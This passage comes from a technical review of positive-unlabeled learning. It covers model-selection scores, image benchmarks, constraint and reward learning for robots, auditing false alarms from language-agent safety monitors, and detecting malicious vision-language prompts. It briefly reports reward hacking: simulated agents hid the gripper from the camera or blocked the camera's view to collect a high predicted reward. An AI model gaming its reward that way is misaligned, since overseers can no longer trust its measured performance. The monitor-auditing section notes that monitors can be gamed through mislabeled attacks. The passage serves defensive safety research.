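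| Types accepted | Lee and Liu's score | Proxy accuracy | Proxy area | True loss, with wrong acceptances weighted nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 1.48 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| A and B | 1.07 | 1.68 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 1.80 |

In the three-type example, all three scores are highest for accepting A and B, which is the best choice if both kinds of mistake count equally. With the nine-to-one weighting, accepting A alone is better, but none of the scores reflects that. An engineer could instead estimate the weighted loss as 9(U − πT) + π(1 − T), but assuming that π is 0.85 rather than 0.8 would favor accepting both A and B, as it does in training.

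Sampling noise also affects some scores much more than others. With 200 certified cases and a pool of 1,000, proxy accuracy with the correct π would almost always rank accepting A and B above accepting A alone. The proxy areas of these two rules differ by only 0.01, and chance would reverse their order in more than a quarter of samples. Lee and Liu's score would rank accepting everything above accepting A and B in about one sample in ten. Proxy area is least sensitive when most of the pool is safe, because it multiplies every true difference by 1 − π. At π = 0.8, a true gain of five points appears as one point.

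All three scores depend on the SCAR assumption. In the log where reviewers concentrated on borderline entries, Lee and Liu's score and proxy accuracy are highest for a classifier that accepts everything, while proxy area is highest for one that accepts only type C, the most dangerous type.

### Seventeen algorithms under one protocol

Wang and colleagues tested proxy accuracy and proxy area while comparing 17 algorithms published between 2015 and 2024. They used 20,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, 6,000 pictures from ImageNette, 4,000 handwritten digits and 13,000 letters. For each dataset, they defined the positive class in two ways. On CIFAR-10, the first definition covered airplanes, cars, birds, ships and trucks. The second covered birds, cats, dogs, horses and trucks, a less natural group, and all but one of the algorithms scored lower on it.

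The researchers trained every algorithm on three random splits of the data, with ten random choices of settings for each split, and saved results every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They used each score to pick one model from the resulting pool of about 2,000 candidates per split. For comparison, they also picked models by "oracle accuracy", the accuracy on validation data with true labels.

On the first CIFAR-10 task, choosing models by proxy accuracy instead of oracle accuracy typically lowered an algorithm's test accuracy by about one point. The drop was much larger for Holistic-PU, which classifies unlabeled cases by how their scores change during training. Its test accuracy fell from 81.8% to 50.2% because the models chosen by proxy accuracy classified nearly every image as positive, and only half of the test images were. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

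Proxy area was useful for choosing models that rank images well, but not for choosing accurate ones. For the algorithm P3MIX-E, it picked models that had an area of 0.93 but classified every image as positive. On ImageNette, the model it picked for another algorithm, VPU, had an area of 0.82 but recognized fewer than one positive in a thousand. Both algorithms' models ranked images well but put the cutoff in the wrong place, which doesn't affect the area. Models chosen by proxy area often had a higher final area than those chosen by oracle accuracy. Someone who uses proxy area therefore has to set the cutoff separately, for example from held-out certified cases.

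### The shift and its correction

The researchers generated the data as a single log, which causes the internal label shift described earlier. In the main experiments, 30% of the positives apparently had labels, which lowered the positive share of the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images from 50% to 41%.

Six of the algorithms assume two separate samples, so without a correction they tend to classify too many examples as positive. One of them is nnPU, which replaces negative risk estimates with zero. On the first CIFAR-10 task, with proxy accuracy as the criterion, uncorrected nnPU classified 91% of the positives and 27% of the negatives as positive. With the correction, these rates fell to 88% and 17%.

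Labeling more positives worsens the problem because it removes more of them from the unlabeled pool. In the experiments, the accuracy of uncorrected methods fell steadily as the number of labeled positives rose, even though the extra labels were all correct.

At each training step, their correction gives the algorithm a small labeled batch as usual, plus a small unlabeled batch with the labeled positives added. This restores the original mixture only if the sizes of the two batches are in the same proportion as the sizes of the two datasets. Here the labeled positives would make up 15% of the combined batch. Combining batches of equal size would make the mixture 71% positive and reverse the direction of the bias.

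The next table gives test accuracy before and after the correction, with models chosen by proxy accuracy. uPU is the unbiased estimator, nnPU-GA is a version of nnPU that takes corrective gradient ascent steps, and PUSB assumes that clearer positives are more likely to have labels. VPU estimates from the data how far a model is from the ideal classifier, and Dist-PU keeps the predicted share of positives close to π.

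| Algorithm | CIFAR-10, first definition | CIFAR-10, second definition | ImageNette, first definition | ImageNette, second definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPU | 80.2 → 85.9 | 66.2 → 77.2 | 71.1 → 75.0 | 60.4 → 72.6 |
| nnPU | 82.0 → 85.5 | 74.3 → 77.7 | 75.6 → 76.5 | 69.8 → 74.4 |
| nnPU-GA | 84.3 → 85.8 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 75.7 → 77.7 | 72.2 → 72.3 |
| PUSB | 81.5 → 86.2 | 75.7 → 79.1 | 72.7 → 76.4 | 71.3 → 73.0 |
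| VPU | 84.9 → 86.4 | 77.0 → 77.7 | 56.4 → 77.5 | 70.4 → 76.3 |
| Dist-PU | 81.6 → 87.1 | 73.5 → 72.6 | 70.4 → 72.0 | 64.0 → 60.4 |
| Best of the other eleven | 86.5 (PUbN) | 78.9 (Robust-PU) | 78.8 (P3MIX-C) | 76.6 (CVIR) |

The correction raised accuracy in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and by an average of four points across all 24. Both exceptions were with Dist-PU, whose accuracy on the second definitions was already low.

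The correction changed the rankings a good deal. On the first CIFAR-10 task, PUbN led before the correction. With it, Dist-PU rose from tenth to first, PUSB from 11th to fifth, and uPU, the oldest method, from 13th to sixth. Robust-PU fell from third to eighth, though its score did not change. But the top ten corrected scores were within 1.6 points, and results varied by up to a point between data splits, so the exact order of these methods means little.

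Dist-PU, PUSB, P3MIX-C and CVIR each performed best on one of the four image tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is best in every case and that some early, simple methods are already strong, so they advise choosing case by case. An engineer without labeled negatives would again have to rely on proxy accuracy, along with an estimate of π, to make that choice.

### PU-Bench and the study by Dai and colleagues

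A second benchmark appeared at the same conference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PU-Bench*, compared 18 methods on eight datasets, in 2,880 evaluations, and varied both the share of positives with labels and the way of choosing them. A third-party summary, Papernotes' *PU-Bench*, describes four ways of choosing:

1. Every positive has the same chance of a label, so SCAR holds.
2. Clear positives have a higher chance.
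3. Borderline positives have a higher chance.
4. The highest-scoring positives all get labels, and the others get none.

The main comparison uses the first of these, separate samples, with 10% of the positives labeled. This avoids the shift that Wang and colleagues identified. But PU-Bench keeps the model with the best F1 score on a validation set, and Wang and colleagues note that the benchmark assumes true labels for that set. According to Papernotes, it also treats π as known. Its scores therefore measure how well each method can do with information that a PU learner wouldn't have.

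The summary gives scores for several methods that also appear in the other benchmark, which allows a rough comparison on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Wang and colleagues, uncorrected | Wang and colleagues, corrected where it applies | PU-Bench, according to Papernotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dist-PU | 81.6% | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| P3MIX-C | 86.4% | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| nnPU | 82.0% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| LBE | 82.7% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

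The four methods rank in the same order in the last two columns, but Dist-PU ranks last in the first. This supports the view that the shift had distorted the uncorrected ranking, although the comparison covers only four methods and the benchmarks may define the positive class differently. Under the second CIFAR-10 definition of the positive class, Dist-PU was far behind nnPU even after the correction.

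A supervised network trained on all the labels reached 94.9% on CIFAR-10, about seven points above the best of these. On brain scans from an Alzheimer's disease study, the supervised network reached 82.0%, compared with 75.0% for Dist-PU and 65.8% for both nnPU and LBE. On handwritten digits, LBE scored 97.2% and the supervised network 96.5%. A network with every label should do at least as well as one with a tenth of the positive labels, so LBE's 0.7-point lead probably comes from the training setup or chance.

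With biased labels, all the methods did worse. PUSB and LBE, which allow for bias, held up better when only 5% of positives had labels. With half of the positives labeled, good methods that assume SCAR, such as VPU, could beat them. Papernotes also reports that nnPU often beat newer methods, took seconds per pass through the data, and used less than 1 GB of graphics memory. VAE-PU, which generates artificial examples, needed 7 to 8 GB and scored 49.2% on CIFAR-10.

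Dai and colleagues compared the parts of PU methods rather than whole methods. They analyzed risk estimators such as uPU, nnPU and Dist-PU separately from methods that guess a label for each unlabeled case, and tested the generic training tricks that many papers add. Testing the parts separately matters because a new method may owe its advantage to one of these tricks. Based on the results, they built a framework that combines label guessing with a new risk estimator, which uses information about sets of cases as well as single cases. They propose the framework as a practical baseline for later work.

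### Newer families of methods

The risk estimators and P3MIX-C, which guesses labels and trains on blends of examples, learn from scores or labels for individual examples. Several recent methods focus on the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each image. Labels are easier to guess when images of the same class have similar lists.

*Positive Unlabeled Learning by Latent Group Aware Meta Disambiguation* (2024) introduced LaGAM, which looks for natural subgroups within the data. In PU-Bench it scored 86.2% on CIFAR-10, about one percentage point above nnPU. Wang and colleagues list it among the methods that rely on validation data with labeled negatives, so it may not reach that score with only positive and unlabeled data.

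*Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces NcPU, a method designed to work without labeled negatives or an estimate of π. The paper reports that earlier methods without such help can trail supervised learning by a wide margin, for example 14.26 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. In NcPU, the network pulls together the representations of images it has provisionally given the same label. Some of those labels are wrong, and under the standard loss wrongly matched pairs pull hardest because their images are least alike. If a correct pair has a similarity of 0.9 and a wrong pair 0, the wrong pair pulls 2.3 times as hard. NcPU takes the square root of the loss, which makes the correct pair pull about 1.4 times as hard as the wrong one.

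NcPU starts by treating every unlabeled image as negative. It keeps a running guess of each image's label, based on whether the image is closer to the typical positive or the typical negative. When the classifier is confident enough that an image is negative, NcPU replaces the guess with a firm negative label, and it returns to the guess if that confidence later drops. It adjusts the confidence threshold automatically during training. Zhao and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods, including on satellite and aerial images of buildings damaged in disasters.

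The certificates and the pool alone don't determine π, so NcPU also has to assume that the classes form separate clusters. Type B in the three-type example violates this assumption because no representation could separate its safe actions from its unsafe ones.

*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning from Positive Unlabeled (PU) Data* also trains representations, and reports an average accuracy gain of almost 2% over earlier methods on six image datasets. The scores for those methods come from two earlier papers, and some of the methods used the true π. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one correction to the training data changed the accuracy of otherwise identical algorithms by four points on average, so a two-point gain over scores taken from other papers is weak evidence of a better method.

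Liu and colleagues' model, PUICL, doesn't need training on each new dataset. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, but has only 1.23 million adjustable parameters. They trained it in advance on synthetic PU datasets, each generated by a different random neural network. An engineer enters the certified cases and the pool as one table, and the model returns a probability for every pool case in a single pass. The pool cases can influence each other's predictions because the mix of cases in the pool is informative.

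On 20 datasets made by hiding labels in public data, PUICL had higher average area under the curve and accuracy than four standard PU methods and was competitive on F1. It needs no tuning for each task, so it doesn't require a validation set for choosing settings. But its assumptions are built into its synthetic training data, while other methods state theirs explicitly. The positives to be labeled were chosen at random, so SCAR held in every training dataset. If a real pool is consistent with several values of π, the model's answer probably depends on how common each kind of dataset was during its training.

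### What randomly drawn labels leave out

Both the main PU-Bench comparison and the experiments by Wang and colleagues gave every positive in a dataset the same chance of being labeled. SCAR therefore holds by construction, though it rarely holds for certificates that reviewers choose to issue. The results show how well methods learn from a random sample of the positives, but not how well they would work if reviewers skipped the hard cases or concentrated on the risky ones.

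This also makes methods for biased labels look worse than they might in practice. On the first CIFAR-10 task, PUe, which weights labels by their estimated propensity, scored 77.9% and LBE scored 82.7%, compared with 85.5% for the corrected nnPU. These gaps show how much performance is lost by correcting for a bias that isn't there. PU-Bench's biased settings are a better test of how much the correction helps, but in those settings labels are chosen by how clearly positive a case is. Reviewers may choose on other grounds, such as how easily they can trace an action's effects. Tests like that of He and colleagues are meant to check whether a particular log resembles any of these settings.

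The labels in these benchmarks come from the original datasets, so no one has deliberately certified a negative as a positive. The negatives in the test data belong to the same classes as those in the unlabeled set, so a classifier is never tested on a new kind of negative. Accuracy counts accepted negatives and rejected positives equally, so it doesn't show how many negatives a classifier accepts. The corrected Dist-PU, which did best on the first CIFAR-10 task, accepted 92% of the positives and 17% of the negatives. Someone who needs a strict limit on unsafe acceptances would have to move its cutoff, and the published accuracies don't show how many positives it would then reject.

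The datasets also have a different mix of classes from a mostly safe log. Half of the CIFAR-10 images in Wang and colleagues' experiments were positive. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* uses 14 datasets in which between about 1% and 14% of cases are positive, which would correspond to a log where almost every action is unsafe. It hides 25%, 50% or 75% of the positives, either at random or with a bias based on their distance from the negatives, and repeats each combination ten times, for 840 runs in total. Results from either kind of dataset may not carry over to a log that is 80% or 95% safe.

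## Learning acceptable behavior from safe demonstrations and unvetted records

In the benchmarks, researchers hid labels at random in a fixed dataset. Someone training a robot is more likely to have recordings of an expert doing a task safely and records of what the robot does as it learns. The recordings cover only the safe behavior the expert needed, and the robot's records change as it improves. A similar difficulty arises in systems built on language models when the only examples known to be safe are those a safety monitor let through.

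### Inferring constraints from an expert

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to adjust its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that it collects as much reward as possible. A reward for taking a short path to the target is easy to write down, but a constraint, such as how close a robot arm may pass to a glass cup, can be much harder. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, infer constraints from demonstrations. They treat every state in a demonstration, such as each position of the arm, as certified safe. The unlabeled pool consists of states that the agent visits while pursuing the reward.

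If the agent earns more reward than an expert who started from the same point, it probably broke a constraint the expert respected. At least one state on its route is then forbidden, but nobody knows which, and most of the others may be safe. Peng and Billard therefore keep only the routes that earn at least as much reward as the demonstration, with an allowance for slightly suboptimal experts. Without the allowance, an expert's needless detour could make a safe shortcut look forbidden.

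The earlier *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) relied on SCAR. Peng and Billard trained a classifier to tell the expert's states from the agent's and lowered its cutoff from 0.5 to c/2, as Elkan and Noto's result allows. Here, SCAR requires the agent to visit safe states in the same proportions as the expert. This is plausible in one of their tasks, where a simulated robot earns reward for following a wide circle but must stay between two walls, because the expert and the agent move in much the same way between the walls.

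It usually fails, because experts visit only the safe states they need. If an expert always passes a cup on the left, the safe states on the right never appear in a demonstration, so their propensity score is zero, and more demonstrations by the same expert would not change that.

The cutoffs in those experiments also don't follow from SCAR. Training gave the expert's states and the agent's states equal total weight, so under SCAR the labeled share of safe states, c, would be 1 / (1 + π). That is at least half, so the cutoff c/2 would be at least 0.25. The researchers treated c as an adjustable setting, and on two of the three tasks they used a cutoff of 0.2, which is too lenient to fit SCAR for any π.

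Their later method drops SCAR and uses the two-step approach, which relies on separable classes. They argue that separability holds here because each state is either forbidden or not. The method repeats the following steps:

1. Train the policy for a while under the constraint learned so far, collect its routes, and discard those that earn too little.
2. For each remaining state in the pool, measure the average distance to the nearest one to three demonstrated states. Mark the state as reliably forbidden if the distance exceeds a threshold.
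3. From each route, add the state that lies closest to the marked ones, since the true boundary may run close to the demonstrations.
4. Train a classifier on the demonstrated states as safe and the marked states as forbidden, including those marked in earlier rounds.

The threshold largely determines which points step 2 marks as forbidden. Suppose a robot has to reach a target one meter away, and an object blocks the middle 20 centimeters of the direct route. The expert goes straight to a point 30 centimeters to the side of the route's midpoint, then straight to the target. The agent takes the direct route through the object. With a threshold of 12 centimeters, step 2 marks the middle 53 centimeters of the agent's route as forbidden. With 20 centimeters it marks 22, which is nearly right, and with 25 it marks only 3 and misses most of the object.

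The demonstrations and the pool don't determine the correct threshold. Peng and Billard describe it as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region and acknowledge that the results depend strongly on it. For an 18-dimensional simulated robot, where distances have no obvious meaning, they chose the threshold by guessing that about 80% of the pool's states were reliably forbidden. That guess serves much the same purpose as an assumed value of π.

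### How well the constraints match

The demonstrations in their experiments came from simulated agents trained with full knowledge of the true constraints. In two tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target without touching obstacles of unknown shape, and the method had only 4 demonstrations in the two-dimensional version and 10 in the three-dimensional one. Its policies had an unsafe rate (the share of steps that broke the true constraint) close to zero. The method also recovered the constraints more accurately than maximum-entropy constraint learning, an established method that treats all the agent's states as forbidden during training and so can forbid states that the expert visited.

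In another task, the arm had to stay within speed limits that the researchers had not given it. The policy trained with the two-step method broke the true limits on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the alternative, whose results varied widely from run to run.

Peng and Billard measured accuracy as the overlap between the learned forbidden region and the true one, divided by the total area that either covers. In the three-dimensional reaching task this figure was only 0.46, even though the policy broke the constraint on fewer than 0.5% of steps. The learned region covered 94% of the truly forbidden states, but only 48% of the states it covered were truly forbidden, so it was about twice as large as the true region. This kind of error rules out some useful routes but does not endanger anything, which makes it acceptable when wrongly accepting unsafe behavior is the greater worry.

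They also tried replacing the trained policy with a formula that turns the arm's velocity away from the boundary of the learned region. The formula guarantees that the arm never enters that region, and it reduced the training time from 13.4 to 4.7 minutes. But the guarantee applies only to the learned constraint, and the arm still broke the true one on 0.15% of steps.

### A pool that changes during training

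Unlike a fixed log of past actions, the unlabeled pool in these methods changes during training, because the classifier shapes the policy and the policy produces the next pool. Once the agent learns to avoid a forbidden area, the pool no longer contains examples from it. A classifier retrained on that pool may start to classify the area as acceptable, and the agent then returns to it. Peng and Billard call this "constraint forgetting" and observed it in maximum-entropy constraint learning. In an obstacle task, that method found most of the forbidden area by round 18 but had lost part of it by round 26, and by round 30 the policy was violating the true constraint again.

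Their remedy is to store the forbidden states from every round in a memory and use them in all later training. Without the memory, the accuracy of the learned constraint kept oscillating in the obstacle task. But if an early round marks a safe state as forbidden because no demonstration came near it, that mistake stays in the training data, and only more demonstrations nearby could outweigh it.

### Learning from the agent's own successes

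Imitation learning has the opposite difficulty, because the pool contains more and more good behavior as training proceeds. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's states from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward for states that the classifier attributes to the expert. This works early in training, when nearly everything the agent does is wrong. Later the agent often succeeds, but the classifier still treats those successes as negative examples. The classifier then has to rely on irrelevant details, such as the lighting in a camera image, to distinguish the agent's successes from the expert's, and the agent stops receiving useful rewards.

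In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) treat the expert's states as verified successes and everything the agent has done as unlabeled data. Positive here means successful, which need not mean safe. They train the classifier with Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative estimator, so it can classify the agent's successes correctly.

They tested this on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another. They used 50 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. All the methods learned to walk nearly as well as the expert. On the lifting task, the PU version came close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL, which failed entirely unless the researchers randomly distorted its training images. On the stacking task, the PU version did much better than GAIL but remained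 below the best possible performance.

Xu and Denil also tested the classifiers directly on the lifting task, using demonstrations and failures held out from training. Both classifiers recognized nearly all the failures. GAIL's classifier accepted fewer and fewer of the new demonstrations as training went on, while the PU classifier kept accepting all of them.

The share of successes in the pool, π, rises as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose its value by trial. A value of 0.5 worked best on the lifting task. Lower values made the classifier label everything a failure, and higher ones made it label everything a success. The formula for a wrong π implies that a fixed value makes the classifier stricter as the agent improves. With an assumed value of 0.5 and a cutoff of 50%, the classifier accepts states with a success probability above 10% when a tenth of the pool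 consists of successes, but only those above 80% when four fifths does. These shifts change few decisions if successes and failures look quite different.

By the end of training, the classifier accepted about half of the agent's states, which Xu and Denil describe as correctly matching π. However, the training objective pushes that share toward the assumed π, so the match is weak evidence that half of the agent's behavior was successful. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which half the classifier accepts depends on how the network tends to generalize. An agent that succeeds in a way no expert demonstrated may still get little reward.

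The same approach can limit reward hacking, where an agent exploits errors in a learned reward. Xu and Denil trained a reward model on states with known rewards, then a PU classifier to recognize states similar to those. The agent receives the predicted reward only in states classified as similar, where the prediction should be reliable, and zero elsewhere. Without this check, one agent learned to drop the object and move its gripper out of the camera's view, where the model still predicted a high reward. Another blocked the camera's view of all the objects. With the check, agents on the lifting task did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

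### Starting from known-bad behavior

Sometimes the verified examples show behavior to avoid. For instance, a company may have records of crashes and a much larger set of ordinary driving records that nobody has reviewed. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) uses only recorded data to train a policy to behave as differently as possible from the bad demonstrations.

Because the bad demonstrations are few, the method uses the pool to estimate what bad behavior looks like. For each state-action pair, it estimates the ratio of the pair's frequency in the bad demonstrations to its frequency in the pool. In the three-type example, with a fair sample of the unsafe actions, these ratios would be 0 for type A, 0.71 for type B and 3.33 for type C. Multiplying the pool's shares by them gives 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the distribution of the unsafe actions. The ratio equals the probability that an action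 is unsafe divided by 1 − π, so it ranks actions by risk without requiring π. The method then learns a value for each action that is low for bad behavior, and trains a policy to copy the pool's actions, giving more weight to those with higher values.

The researchers tested it on simulated robots that collect reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons and penalty points for touching hazards. A run counted as bad if its total penalty exceeded a limit. In the tests below, the pool contained 400 safe runs and 1,600 bad ones. SafeDICE is an earlier method for the same problem.

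| Task | Copying the whole pool: cost | Copying the whole pool: reward | SafeDICE: cost | SafeDICE: reward | UNIQ: cost | UNIQ: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 48.8 | 27.1 | 46.8 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 23.4 |
| Car robot, goals | 52.0 | 34.1 | 50.5 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Point robot, buttons | 118.7 | 29.2 | 114.6 | 28.8 | 19.1 | 10.3 |
| Car robot, buttons | 191.4 | 21.0 | 198.1 | 21.4 | 65.8 | 5.1 |

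UNIQ had the lowest cost in all 12 combinations of task and pool that the researchers tested. On the button tasks it gave up most of the reward, because the high-reward runs were mostly the bad ones. The method does not let an engineer set a cost limit and then maximize reward within it.

Hoang and colleagues argue that, in theory, the ratios make the result independent of the pool's quality. In practice, the cost for the car robot with buttons was 36, 66 or 144, depending on the mix of safe and bad runs in the pool. They also point out that a bad run can contain good actions, which the method also learns to avoid. A hazard that appears in the pool but in none of the bad demonstrations has a ratio of zero, so the method does not train the policy to avoid it.

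The same reversal can help while an agent is still learning. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, Zhang and Guo (2025) use recordings with a few safety violations. They label a decision as risky if a violation followed within a set number of steps and leave every other decision unlabeled, since a decision that caused no violation may have come very close to one. A classifier trained with the non-negative estimator then scores the agent's options, and the agent picks among the least risky. Because the labels depend on outcomes, a dangerous decision that turned out well by luck stays unlabeled.

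### Alarms from agent monitors

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Operators can run a safety monitor over the record of each task, known as a trajectory, and review the ones it flags. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (October 2026), Yan, Gao and colleagues studied four combinations of monitor and test set and found that between 39% and 58% of the flagged trajectories were safe. They aim to put these false alarms at the front of the review queue so that reviewers can clear them first.

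The flagged trajectories form the unlabeled pool, and safe is the positive class. For each combination, the researchers had 40 trajectories verified as safe. The monitor had accepted all 40 but had flagged every safe trajectory in the pool. A safe trajectory in the pool therefore has a propensity score of zero, and weighting cannot correct for that.

This greatly affects estimates of π. The researchers calculated the ratio of pool share to certified share in the region where trajectories look most like the certified ones. Safe trajectories that trigger an alarm are rare in that region, so the ratio is very small.

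| Test set and monitor | Alarms to rank | Safe among them | True safe share | Ratio from unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench, AgentDoG 1.5 | 56 | 30 | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| ATBench, Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 57.9% | 2.4% |
| TraceSafe, AgentDoG | 269 | 122 | 45.4% | 1.0% |
| TraceSafe, StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39.4% | 1.3% |

Under SCAR, such a ratio would be an upper limit on π, apart from sampling error. Here, an engineer who treated it as one would conclude that at least 97% of the alarms were genuine, though 239 of the 510 were false. Yan and colleagues use the ratio only as a setting in their method and do not present it as an estimate of the safe share.

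### Ranking the alarms

They scored each ranking by average precision, which is the share of false alarms in the queue down to each false alarm, averaged over all false alarms. They also counted the false alarms that reviewers would find by checking the first 27, 52 or 104 alarms, which are 5%, 10% and 20% of each queue. The first row of the table shows the average result for a random order, calculated from the numbers of alarms above.

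| Ranking | Average precision | False alarms in first 27 | In first 52 | In first 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 51 | 12.6 | 24.4 | 48.9 |
| The monitor's own scores | 53.39 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Non-negative estimator | 53.41 | 12.7 | 24.7 | 52.3 |
| Expectation-maximization for biased labels | 54.11 | 12.0 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| One-class support vector machine | 57.74 | 14.0 | 29.0 | 52.0 |
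| Small language model as a judge | 57.78 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA, the best existing PU method | 59.17 | 17.0 | 31.0 | 53.3 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 64.44 | 22.7 | 37.0 | 65.0 |

The non-negative estimator did no better than the monitor's own scores, and neither was much better than chance. Bekker and Davis's expectation-maximization procedure hardly helped, as one would expect when no safe case in the pool had any chance of being labeled. The one-class method, which ignores the pool, beat six of the eight existing PU methods that the researchers tested. Trying to subtract safe behavior from the pool of alarms therefore mostly did not help.

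A language model that judged each trajectory from scratch needed no verified examples and found more false alarms among the first 27 than any existing PU method. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small, and the study doesn't show how a larger one would have done.

The new method first trains a classifier to separate the verified trajectories from the alarms. The boundary between them reflects what triggers the monitor and does not directly measure safety. The method shifts each verified trajectory's numerical representation toward that boundary to approximate what safe behavior might look like on the other side. It then trains a network to score the verified examples above the alarms, but lowers an alarm's score less if it already looks like a plausible false alarm. Networks trained from different random starting points ranked the alarms differently, so the researchers trained another network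 on each alarm's median rank across three of them. Finally, they adjusted the order using similarities between tasks and between alarms.

The tiny ratio, rounded up, sets the total protection for plausible false alarms. That total is equivalent to nine alarms over the four queues, although 239 alarms were false. Yet average precision stayed between 61.5 and 64.4 when the ratio was changed to anywhere from half to eight times its value. The method evidently doesn't depend on an accurate π, which could not be obtained from the data.

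A basic PU network without these additions reached 58.4. Adapting the verified examples and protecting plausible false alarms, the steps aimed at the monitor's selection, raised this to 60.4, only about a third of the total gain. Combining several networks raised it to 61.9, and the final adjustment brought it to 64.4. Having more verified examples helped more, with the average precision rising from 59.3 with 10 per setting to 66.5 with 80.

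### A larger test, and what a high rank means

With only 510 alarms, the differences in the first 27 amount to a few trajectories. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on Agent-SafetyBench, a larger test set, with two monitors and 4,054 alarms. Of these, 638 (16%) were false, with rates of 9% for one monitor and 26% for the other. The false-alarm rates of 39–58% in the main study are therefore not typical of monitors in general.

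| Ranking | Average precision | False alarms in first 1% | In first 5% | In first 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own scores | 16.98 | 5 | 34 | 121 |
| Non-negative estimator | 19.40 | 8 | 45 | 143 |
| PULDA | 24.39 | 23 | 66 | 186 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 28.72 | 32 | 94 | 241 |

The new method beat PULDA by 4.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.6, and was ahead in each of six categories of risk. More than half of the false alarms were in one category, unsafe information and misinformation. In the other five, only about one alarm in nine was false.

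The first 5% of the queue holds the roughly 200 alarms that the method ranked most likely to be safe. Of these, 94 were false, and the rest were genuine warnings about unsafe behavior. Even in the first 1%, roughly nine of about 40 were genuine. In the smaller study, about four of the first 27 were genuine, so 84% were safe. Dismissing the top-ranked alarms without review would therefore fail the 0.9 cutoff in both tests.

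Some alarms will also rank highest even when every alarm is genuine. Neither the scores nor the data determine a cutoff above which an alarm is probably safe. Yan and colleagues state that a high-ranked alarm "is not certified safe", and their method does not override any of the monitor's decisions. An operator who wanted to dismiss a group of alarms without reading them would need to audit a random sample of that group.

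The verified examples can also be mislabeled. Yan and colleagues suggest that trajectories a monitor confidently accepts are reliable safe examples because monitors tend to be cautious. But if nobody else checks those trajectories, any attack among them will be labeled safe, and the method will learn to rank similar attacks as false alarms.

Reviewing the queue would produce better training data. In the smaller study, the first 104 alarms reviewed would include about 65 safe and 39 unsafe trajectories. An operator could use these labeled examples to rank the remaining alarms with ordinary supervised learning, because they cover both classes and come from the same side of the monitor's boundary as those alarms. They would not be a random sample, however, because reviewers would have selected them by rank.

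### Unlabeled prompts

In *VLMGuard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) go further and train a detector without any certified examples. The detector finds malicious prompts to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They train it on unlabeled prompts like those that users send, and assume that malicious prompts are rare (π is their share) and unlike the rest.

The method works in two stages:

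1. For each prompt, take the list of numbers that the model computes internally at one of its layers, and subtract the average over the pool. Find the few directions in which the results vary most, and give a prompt a high score if it lies far out along them. Prompts above a threshold become the suspected malicious set.
2. Train a small network to separate the suspected set from the rest, and use it on new prompts.

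If nearly all prompts are benign, the average is close to a typical benign prompt, and malicious ones tend to lie further from it. But differences in style can also move a prompt away from the average. When the researchers paraphrased benign prompts by translating them into another language and back, the prompts' first-stage scores rose and overlapped more with those of malicious prompts. The second-stage network kept the two groups further apart.

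When one prompt in 200 was malicious, the method used the internal numbers of the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and reached an average area under the curve of 0.948 over three test sets. Asking GPT-5.4 directly whether each prompt was malicious gave 0.894. The method also did well when trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another.

The researchers describe the method as needing no extra human annotation, but they used a validation set of 100 labeled prompts to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. They compared settings by area under the curve and balanced accuracy, which both require examples of each class, so someone had to identify some malicious prompts beforehand. Their smallest pool contained a single malicious prompt, so the validation set must have contained at least as many malicious examples as that pool. Fang and colleagues also report stable results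 when 90% of the pool was malicious, which the argument from rarity does not explain.

When malicious prompts are rare, a detector with a high area under the curve can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the area is 0.948 and the scores of benign and malicious prompts follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. A cutoff that catches 90% of malicious prompts would then also flag about 15% of benign ones. If five of 1,000 prompts are malicious, the detector would flag four or five of them and about 154 benign prompts, so about 97% of its alarms would be false.
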